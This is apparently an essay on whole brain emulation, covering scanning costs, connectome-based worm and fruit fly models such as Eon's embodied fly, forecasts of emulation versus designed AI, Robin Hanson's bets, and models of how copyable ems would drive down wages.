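Distillation probably works best for short stretches of behaviour. To learn how a person's beliefs and memories change over years, the smaller network might need examples that cover years, and running the original em for one year at human speed would cost $350 million. The result might also not be an emulation, because a network that copied only the em's behaviour would be what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation, and it could fail in new situations. If the smaller network learned from the activity inside each brain region instead, it might keep more of the original's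 reliability.

### Why capable AI would still need time

The essay estimates that even very capable AI would need about a year to produce an em, or six months if nearly everything works at the first attempt, because the laboratory work is slow. Fixing and expanding the tissue alone takes at least several weeks, however many machines are available.

The essay's $4 billion cost estimate also doesn't match its schedule. That sum buys enough microscopes to scan a human brain in a year, but the schedule allows only two to four months. Finishing that quickly would take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, which would cost $12 billion to $24 billion. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. AI could speed up manufacturing, but the work would have to start before the functional model was ready.

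A much better scanner could change this, and the author admits not looking very hard for one that a superintelligence might invent. Known methods for scanning a living brain fall far short. Functional MRI blurs together everything within about a tenth of a millimetre, and the best light microscopes see only about a millimetre deep. As long as scanning destroys the brain, a team that discovers it has missed an important protein can't scan the same person again. The team therefore has good reason to test the whole process on mice first, and perhaps monkeys, even if an AI is confident it will work.

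The schedule also ends when the human scan is complete, so it leaves out the time needed to check that the em can learn for months without going wrong. At five times human speed, the em would take about ten weeks to go through a year of experience.

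## Laboratory results from animal brains

The engineering estimates all assume that a simulation built from a good enough map of a brain and the right rules for its neurons would behave as the brain did. Researchers can't test this on a person yet, but they can test it on worms and flies because they have complete connectomes of both. So far, wiring has predicted a surprising amount about simple reflexes and much less about everything else, and none of the leading models of these animals learns.

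### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. Since then, researchers have mapped about ten worms, of both sexes and at five stages of development. Decades after the first map, nobody had emulated the worm, which suggests that a connectome alone is not enough.

One of the most detailed attempts is BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, mainly those involved in sensing and movement. The team adjusted the connection strengths until the correlations between the model neurons' activity matched those in recordings of living worms. They then connected the model to a simulated body in simulated fluid, where it wriggled towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do.

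The team had to adjust the synapses' strengths because the connectome doesn't show them. Recordings can fill in only part of this gap, since the best methods capture about half of the worm's neurons at once. BAAIWorm also models only 136 neurons, or 45 percent of the total, while Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent. Its synapses stay fixed while it moves, so it can't learn from where it has been, as a real worm does when it learns to avoid bacteria that have made it ill.

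### A fly brain without a body

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, led from Princeton, published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned a version of this map into a working model with very few additions.

Each neuron in their model has a voltage that incoming signals push up or down. Without input, the voltage drifts back to −52 millivolts. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. This is called a leaky integrate-and-fire model. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which is the same for the whole brain and is the only number the team was free to choose. Software predicts from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.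 The team did not train the model on any behaviour.

The team first switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of a hundred, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The researchers then tested the model against living flies, bred so that light would activate one type of neuron at a time. They tested 106 types from the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of these would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. Overall, 95 percent of the predictions were correct, though predicting "no" every time would have been correct for 87 percent. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that trigger this response.

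Some of the model's predictions were surprising. Researchers had suggested that one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracts flies to mildly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though less strongly than bitter taste does, and both predictions held in living flies. It also predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would not activate an important grooming neuron, despite having 78 synapses directly onto it, and imaging confirmed this.

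The team could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 percent were correct, or 84 percent without the test of 106 types. The model missed a neuron called Phantom, which triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so Phantom had nothing to inhibit. The model also missed Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues point out that in worms, too, wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads, because neurons also signal outside their synapses. They don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, so most of the tests check only whether a neuron becomes active or a behaviour occurs.

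Other fly models have had similar results. *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a model from Harvard's Kempner Institute that identified ten types of neuron likely to coordinate grooming. The researchers tested one in living flies and confirmed its role. Another group built 50 versions of the fly's visual system from its wiring and trained them to process simple films as a fly would. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the models' activity almost entirely matched the results of 26 earlier studies. But Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded from many types of visual neuron and found that types with similar connections did not necessarily respond to similar things. Clandinin compares the models to a pointillist painting, which gives a good overall picture but shows little if you look closely at one dot.

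### Eon's embodied fly

On 8 March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, announced that it had put the fly brain into a body. In its video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, called it "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

Two days later the company explained how the fly works. As Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes it, the system repeats four steps:

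1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a few "descending" neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into simple instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". (For feeding, it reads MN9.)
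4. Separate controllers move the body's 87 joints for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The connectome therefore accounts for some parts of the behaviour and not others.

| Part of the behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| When to groom or feed | The connectome model, through neurons that Eon selected |
| Direction and speed of walking | A few descending neurons, with conversions set by hand |
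| How the legs and joints move | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Vision | A separate trained model, which hardly affects what the fly does |
| Hunger, memory and learning | Largely missing |

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands from the brain into steps. Eon's model leaves out all of these neurons and uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry these commands. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but it means the copied brain contributes almost nothing to the way the fly moves, which is the most lifelike thing in the video.

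The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a three-line script would produce much the same video by making the virtual fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment. Carboncopies, which supports research on brain emulation, wants developers to compare the model's neural activity with a living fly's, for example in the neurons that track which way the fly is facing.

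To make this point, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, connected a model of the worm's connectome to the virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. This "digital sphinx" could walk. Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the visual model, told The Transmitter for its article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected in this way might also walk.

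The sphinx shows that lifelike walking is not evidence of an accurate brain. The sphinx is weaker evidence about how Eon's fly chooses what to do. Eon's own account describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand, although The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts. With hand-set links, a shuffled brain would probably fail to pass the sugar signal to MN9, as it did in Shiu's test. So the connectome very likely affects when the fly feeds and grooms. Running the complete fly with a shuffled connectome would settle the question, but Eon's account doesn't report such a test.

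Some evidence also suggests that a fly's wiring is useful for controlling a fly's body. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the whole-brain connectome as the structure of a network and trained it to move a simulated fly. It needed less training than networks with other structures. But the training makes it a different kind of model from Shiu's, whose behaviour comes from the connectome alone.

### What the 91 percent measures

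Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy", but neither the announcement nor the technical account defines the figure. It sounds as if the virtual fly does what a real fly would do 91 percent of the time. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, complained about the missing definition in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, an article for The Verge, and added that the virtual fly does not fly.

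The number most likely comes from Shiu's 2024 paper, where 91 percent of the 164 tested predictions were correct. If so, it describes the brain model before it had a body, and covers only feeding and grooming. Many of the predictions were that activating a particular neuron would do nothing. The number doesn't measure how well the virtual fly walks or finds food, or how much of a fly's range of behaviour the model reproduces.

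Shiu has accepted part of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg stands by the claim, arguing that there are different levels of upload. But by that standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, as *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out, and so is any other model that uses some anatomical wiring.

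### Maps that include the nerve cord

Since Eon's announcement, researchers have filled one of the gaps it exposed. *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) reports that a connectome joining a female fly's brain to its nerve cord appeared in June 2026. In September, a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published one for a male. According to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, more neurons than any earlier brain map. With maps like these, a model could follow a signal from the eye through the brain to the motor neurons that move the legs, instead of passing it to a trained controller.

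The male map took about ten years to make. A company blog, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), puts the proofreading effort at 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. It also reports that even in this "complete" connectome, only 40 percent of the synaptic connections have a proofread neuron at both ends.

Within days of the release, hobbyists had posted videos of the male fly's brain playing Doom and Minecraft. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind several of these projects. Most don't show a full loop from sensing to movement. One fly plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, but its builder said that the fly was overtrained on one song and makes little use of what it sees.

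The new maps also let researchers compare individuals. Fly circuits are very similar from one animal to the next, but not identical. Because of this similarity, researchers can combine data from many animals to model a typical fly. But an em has to copy one particular person, and nobody has yet shown that a model built from one fly's connectome behaves more like that fly than like another.

### Fish, mice and human tissue

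Young zebrafish may be the best animals for studying how brain structure relates to function. They are transparent, so a microscope can record neurons in about 80 percent of the brain while the animal is alive. Researchers have also scanned whole zebrafish brains in enough detail to see synapses, and proofreading is under way. Januszewski and Jain describe a new preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and wiring from the same fish. Such paired data are very rare, and without them nobody can directly check whether a model built from an animal's wiring reproduces that animal's neural activity.

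In mammals, researchers have so far mapped only small pieces of brain. The largest mapped part of a mouse brain, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same size as the mouse sample, less than a millionth of the whole human brain.

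Researchers therefore infer most of the wiring in models of these brains. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, describes a model of 230,000 neurons in a column of mouse visual cortex, about 0.3 percent of the neurons in a mouse's brain. The human-sized simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons can't reproduce any individual's memories, because its wiring is statistical.

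Nobody knows whether the simple simulated neurons that worked for fly feeding would be good enough for a larger brain. One commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that they might work even better there, because each cell in a network of a hundred neurons has a special job, while most cells in a very large network are interchangeable. The commenter adds that artificial networks still work after engineers add noise or remove many connections. Another commenter replies that the errors from those changes are mostly independent, so they tend to cancel out. The reply is the stronger argument, because leaving out neuropeptides or learning affects the whole network at once, as using a wrong learning rule would.

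### Why a model has to learn

Zanichelli and colleagues list what a model needs to count as even a "minimal brain emulation". The standard is demanding, and Shiu's fly model was built for a different purpose, but comparing the model with the list shows how much is still missing.

| Property | Minimal brain emulation | Shiu's fly model |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete and verified | Complete for the brain |
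| Extent | Roughly the whole body's neurons | Brain only |
| Neurons | Several compartments, many cell types | Identical points that excite or inhibit |
| Chemical modulation | Several interacting systems | None |
| Plasticity | Synapses strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear | None |

Nobody knows whether an emulation needs everything in the middle column. Modelling neurons as points instead of compartments might be enough. But without plasticity, the model can't learn to avoid an odour as every fly can. Flies that get an electric shock whenever they smell a certain odour learn to avoid it. Eon's fly would walk into it every time, and Andregg acknowledges that it can't form long-term memories.

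Another reason Hanson's em needs plasticity is that it has to do the original person's job. A lawyer with frozen synapses might still know the law, but she could not remember which client she had spoken to that morning. So a perfect copy of a brain's wiring, with neurons that fire correctly, would still not be an em in Hanson's sense until it could learn.

A connectome doesn't supply this ability, since it records the brain at a single moment, but it can help researchers discover the rules. Januszewski and Jain helped a team combine the wiring of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to work out how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. They consider this the most complete account so far of how learning works in a vertebrate brain. It covers one specialised circuit, but it is a step towards the least developed part of the functional model.

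### Digital twins fitted to brain scans

Some "digital brain" projects aren't trying to copy a brain neuron by neuron. Stanford University announced one such project, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the head, so each reading combines the activity of a great many neurons.

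A connectome-based model starts from the parts of a brain and asks what they do together. A digital twin of this kind starts from what a brain did and looks for a network that would have given the same readings. It may predict a person's response to a new picture very well without containing any of that person's synapses. In Zanichelli's terms it is a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, because the scans hold far less information than the brain. (Shiu's suggestion that Eon's fly be called a "digital twin" uses the term more loosely, since that fly does have a copied connectome.)

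Others, including Meta and Neuralink, have released or started building models of this type, and The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in them. Brunton and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault disagree about whether such models can also explain how brains work. For emulation, explanation matters less than whether the model has the same internal causes as the original. Better digital twins could be valuable in medicine and might imitate people well enough to do some of their work. They would then be AI trained on brain data, and would not show that anyone could port a mind in the way Hanson described.

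### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Neuroscientists have reason to distrust large promises. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, said in a TED talk that a human brain could be built in ten years. In 2015 the project published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a rat's cortex. The team had no map of the wiring, so they worked out from samples how each type of cell usually connects and had a computer generate the connections.

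By then the European Union had backed a much larger effort, the Human Brain Project, with plans to spend about a billion euros. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised its narrow aims and its management. The project later focused more on shared databases, brain atlases and software. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

Proponents of emulation reply that the data and tools are now much better. In 2009 the worm was the only animal with a complete connectome, but modellers can now download one for a fly's entire nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons each second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. They also recommend starting with complete data from small animals instead of building a large brain from guessed wiring. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation,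 so slow progress may partly reflect a lack of effort.

This is a good answer to the claim that the Human Brain Project proved emulation hopeless, but it doesn't justify confidence about dates. The worm's wiring has been available for forty years and there is still no faithful emulation, so mapping is only part of the problem. Overpromising also continues. The Verge reports that Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, although no mouse connectome exists.

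The scientists whose work the Allen Institute describes are more modest. They think full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish could take three to eight years, and a human one a few decades. A virtual fly that learned to avoid an odour, and later forgot, at the same rates as the real fly it was copied from would be much better evidence for these estimates than another simulation with billions of neurons.

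## Forecasts, surveys and bets on which comes first

Most people who publish a date for brain emulation or human-level AI consider only one of the two, and their definitions differ. One forecaster may mean a single human brain running in a laboratory, while another means software that can replace every office worker. Using their dates to judge which will come first requires allowing for these differences.

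### Dates for emulation

The often-quoted date of 2064 for whole brain emulation comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. Because Sandberg also co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, it is easy to credit the date to the wrong document. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random. Sandberg ran this one 100,000 times, and each run has five steps:

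1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. The draws centre on about level 5 of the roadmap, with a spread of one level, and the result determines how much computing is required.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past computer prices, so that computing gets cheaper for a while and then levels off. The hardware is ready when the budget buys enough of it.
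4. Draw a year within the next thirty for serious research to begin. Add a scanning time that averages about ten years, and a much more variable time for the neuroscience.
5. Take the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

In Sandberg's model, the median date for whole brain emulation is 2064. Half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent come before 2040. These figures exclude the 20 percent of runs in which computers never become good enough, and they assume that the neuroscience can be solved. The results also depend heavily on the choice of price data and curve. With an older series of computer prices, the median is 2059, but 51 percent of runs never succeed. With a plain exponential curve, which follows the slower long-run trend in prices, the median is 2115. Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

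Hardware arrived last in 56 percent of the successful runs, and neuroscience in 35 percent. More recent cost estimates suggest that hardware is less likely to be last. At the LessWrong essay's central figure of $40,000 an hour, a billion dollars would already run one em for nearly three years. If that essay's level of detail is enough to emulate a brain, the largest of Sandberg's budgets can buy the hardware today, and the date depends on scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg considered the neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can identify comparable projects until they know what kind of problem it is.

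Whether hardware or neuroscience comes last also affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will have working animal emulations for years while they wait for computers big enough for a human one. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow a long period of little apparent progress. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter compares emulation to picking the lock on a more advanced civilisation's nanotechnology. Better tools produce no nanotechnology until the lock opens, so a forecaster has no trend in results to extend.

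Max Schons gives earlier dates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He led the project behind the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, and he bases his dates on cost trends and discussions with more than fifty researchers. He thinks a well-tested emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years with about $100 million in funding. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human twenty to fifty years longer, which would put a human emulation between the late 2060s and the end of the century.

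Costs have fallen enough to make the mouse date more plausible than it sounds. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks a map could be made in about five years for $100 million. But the American programme he describes aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033, which leaves little of the decade to make the map and turn it into a working model.

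Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many people. A generic brain would not be an em in Hanson's sense, and employers would have to educate it before it could work. The first em should therefore come later than Schons's date.

### Dates for designed AI

All the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

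They used several methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the group's simulation that match its estimate of AI's current effect gives a median of February 2027.

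The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Much of the underlying data, including METR's study, comes from one company. An effect this large was very unlikely in the simulation, so the February date comes from a small and unusual set of runs. Lifland and colleagues could not work out why the model had been wrong. When they also required the runs to match a smaller effect in May, the dates moved later.

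The AI Futures Project has also changed its dates quickly before. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the lower threshold, an Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months.

A larger panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Respondents predicted when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median expert's median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, who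 have unusually good records at prediction, said 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, someone who held all the median expert's views would give even odds of it happening by about 2057.

The demanding definition explains part of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. An AI could take over AI research and still be worse than good professionals in a few other occupations, and the panel might take years to agree. But Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, so the two groups also disagree about the pace of progress.

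One of the panel's forecasts already looks too low. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late. It doesn't refute a date of 2050 for every office job, because AI has improved especially fast at software.

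The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil is between the two groups. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an earlier conversation in which his median was 2055 to 2060, but for American economic growth above 5 percent a year rather than for full automation. He was cautious then partly because AI had made slow progress at acting independently, at common sense and at routine physical work. Evolution took a very long time to produce some of these abilities, which suggests that they are harder than they look.

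| Forecaster | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | One human emulation running at normal speed, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 |
| Schons | A generic human brain emulation | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team without AI | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AI can do nearly all office work | 2050, if before 2100 |
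| Erdil, as reported by Patel | Full automation | 2040 |

Even Erdil's forecast has designed AI arriving before whole brain emulation. Sandberg's model gives emulation a 2.4 percent chance of arriving before 2040, and Schons's optimistic date for emulating a generic brain is several years after 2040.

Only the expert panel's dates for designed AI leave the order in doubt. If emulation is possible, and the two arrival dates are drawn independently from the panel's estimates for designed AI and Sandberg's for emulation, a rough calculation puts emulation first about two times in five. This probably overstates emulation's chances, because designed AI could reach human level in most respects well before a panel agreed that it could do nearly every office job cheaply. But the calculation does show that the order depends mainly on how long designed AI takes. If it takes most of the century, emulation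 could come first without being developed especially fast.

### What people have said about the order

In the early 2010s, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups about human-level machine intelligence. They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to it and let respondents choose more than one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that the groups gave similar answers except about whole brain emulation. None of the respondents from the hundred most-cited AI researchers chose it, compared with 46 percent of those who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

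The question behind the 46 percent figure didn't ask what would arrive first, so the figure doesn't show support for Hanson's order. Someone could expect work on emulation to teach AI designers useful things about the brain without expecting anyone to finish an em. Neither group of respondents was neutral. The most-cited researchers had built their careers on designed AI, while people who went to conferences on general AI had chosen to spend time on speculative routes to it.

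Hanson bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that whole brain emulations would come before "de novo AGI", meaning general AI built from scratch rather than copied from a brain. Barnett then posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus. By October 2024, 71 forecasters together gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning.

Hanson also made a bet with Joshua Fox at even odds, with these terms:

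- **When it is settled.** They will judge the bet when machine minds of at least human level first control more computing power than biological humans do. Human brains count as their equivalent in computing.
- **Who wins.** Hanson wins if minds based on brain emulations control more of the machines' share, and Fox wins otherwise.
- **The stake.** The loser pays whatever $3,000, invested in a stock index fund when they made the bet, has become worth.
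- **Borderline cases.** They will ask whether the machines are closer to a copy of the cell connections in one particular brain, or to the general algorithms in the AI journals of the time.
- **Cancellation.** The bet is void if the terms no longer make much sense.

Counting computing power instead of minds slightly favours Hanson, because a brain emulation would need far more hardware than an AI doing the same work. Large language models would count in Fox's favour, because nobody copies their connections from a brain.

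Hanson reasoned that recreating a complicated, well-adapted system from scratch takes a huge amount of effort. People don't redesign languages, cities or legal codes when they can adapt the old ones, and the economy has adapted to human minds in great detail. He therefore expected machines that could inherit most of that detail at once to have an advantage. But language models also inherit some of it through text, so the argument favours emulation only to the extent that the detail they miss matters for the work.

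### Hanson's changing dates

Hanson's 1994 argument was about which comes first and does not depend on a date. In 2008, he counted economic doublings to estimate when the next era of growth would begin, and got a range from already overdue to about 2075. When he presented his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, he put the transition "in the next century or so". In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he put it in "the next few centuries".

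Robin Hanson's dates for AI itself are similarly late. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was at least a century away, and perhaps several. When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median of about 2150 for human-level AI in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. He thought emulation only "a bit more likely" than language models to reach that level first.

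Hanson's median date for human-level machines of any kind was 86 years later than Sandberg's for a human emulation, so he was not unusually optimistic about emulation. He favoured emulations to come first because he expected designed AI to take so long.

Hanson had two reasons for expecting this. Impressive demonstrations had persuaded him to leave graduate school in physics for AI research in 1983, but he later concluded that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950 without human-level AI following. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Hanson also proposed a more objective test, comparing spending on AI with spending on human workers. AI's share was tiny and had long been rising very slowly.

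Revenue is a sensible test, but the evidence was already starting to go against Hanson. He had bet that the GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and the forecasters on Barnett's site gave him a 1 percent chance of winning. Past demonstrations had impressed people without earning much, so revenue on this scale was a sign that language models were different. Hanson also published his date of 2150 before the 2026 measurements of AI doing AI research, which are much stronger evidence against so long a wait.

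## What economic models say about human income

Most people live on their wages, and workers that can be manufactured would compete with them directly. Economists who model what people would live on instead usually assume that courts keep enforcing contracts and property rights. Under that assumption, wages could fall below the cost of keeping a person alive, while people who own shares or land become rich.

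### Why copying lowers wages

In 1994, Hanson derived the fall in wages from the case of an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more of her. An investor offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start with only what the original knew. The original might reasonably agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy wouldn't need savings, because it could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

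As long as a copy can earn more than its running costs and loan repayments, somebody gains by making another. Each copy adds a lawyer to the market, which lowers the wage for all lawyers. Copying stops when the wage falls to the lowest that any capable em will accept.

For example, suppose 100,000 human contract lawyers each earn $160,000 a year, and the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. Suppose also that a copy needs $10,000 a year: $4,000 for power and upkeep, $4,000 for the loan, and $2,000 for whatever else makes its life worth living.

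| Lawyers | Yearly wage | Left over after a copy's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $160,000 | $150,000 |
| 400,000 | $80,000 | $70,000 |
| 1.6 million | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 6.4 million | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 25.6 million | $10,000 | nothing |

Clients can hire either human or emulated lawyers, so both earn the same wage. Total pay rises from $16 billion to $256 billion, but 25.6 million lawyers share it, which leaves $10,000 each. A human lawyer who needs $30,000 a year for food and rent has to leave the profession well before copying stops.

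The final wage depends on the cost of a copy, and demand for legal work affects only how many copies are made. If clients wanted little more legal work, so that doubling the number of lawyers cut the wage to a quarter, copying would stop at 400,000 lawyers, and the wage would again be $10,000. The argument therefore applies only once an em costs less than the worker it would replace, which is not the case at the estimated running cost of $40,000 an hour.

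Bill Woolsey, a commenter on the economics site Econlib (2016), asked why anyone would want so many ems. In Thomas Malthus's theory of population, wages fall to subsistence because people's desire for sex leads them to have many children, but ems have no such urge to copy themselves. Hanson argues that investors would copy ems for profit, and that wages would fall to subsistence even if only a few ems were willing to be copied, provided they didn't agree among themselves to keep wages high.

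Wages wouldn't fall in every trade at once. Early ems might lack good bodies, so they would probably replace programmers before janitors. Clients who want original ideas may also get less from a thousand copies of one mind than from a thousand different people. But if a trade pays well enough to cover the cost of learning it, an investor can lend an em the money to train and then copy the trained em.

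The bioethicist James Hughes objected that governments can raise pay through minimum wages and safety laws. Hanson replied in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007) that pay far above the cost of a copy would "prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing at all". In the example, a minimum wage of $40,000 would stop the copying at 1.6 million lawyers, preventing 94 percent of the copies. If clients wanted little extra legal work, the same minimum wage would stop the copying at 200,000 lawyers, half of them human, preventing about three quarters of the copies. The 94 percent figure probably fits the whole economy better, because investors would build more equipment for the extra workers to use.

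Hughes agreed that such laws would mean fewer ems but didn't count this as a loss, because he thinks only people who already exist have rights. Hanson does, because he thinks it is good to create someone whose life is worth living. They disagree about ethics, but both accept that a government could keep wages up only by limiting the number of copies.

### Who gets copied

Suppose two equally good lawyers agree to become ems. One wants at least $20,000 a year for each of her copies, and the other accepts $10,000. Once the wage drops below $20,000, the first lawyer makes no more copies, and her existing copies no longer find the work worthwhile. All 25.6 million lawyers could then be copies of the second lawyer. In this way, a willingness to keep working for low pay could become normal among ems, even though very few people have it.

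In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that once investors have scanned only about a thousand people and found a thousand useful small changes to make to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of renting an em's hardware. Most wages would go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person.

Talented ems would earn little more than others, because the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as the worst. In a passage of the book that appears on Econlib, Hanson infers that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than people do today, because lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

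Hanson expects that, after many rounds of copying, the most common values will be those that earn a lineage the best long-term return. Ems who dislike being copied become a smaller share of the population. Ems who copy themselves just because they enjoy the company multiply at first, but later run short of money. Attitudes to death change too. An em might regard the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, and so accept work that others would refuse.

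In a book review on his blog, Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts most of Hanson's economics but fears that selection would go much further. Employers could give ems the equivalent of a permanent dose of stimulants, without the bodily side effects, or control the reward centres of their brains. Alexander believes these workers would only ever want to think about their current task. The economy could then keep growing while almost nobody in it enjoyed anything.

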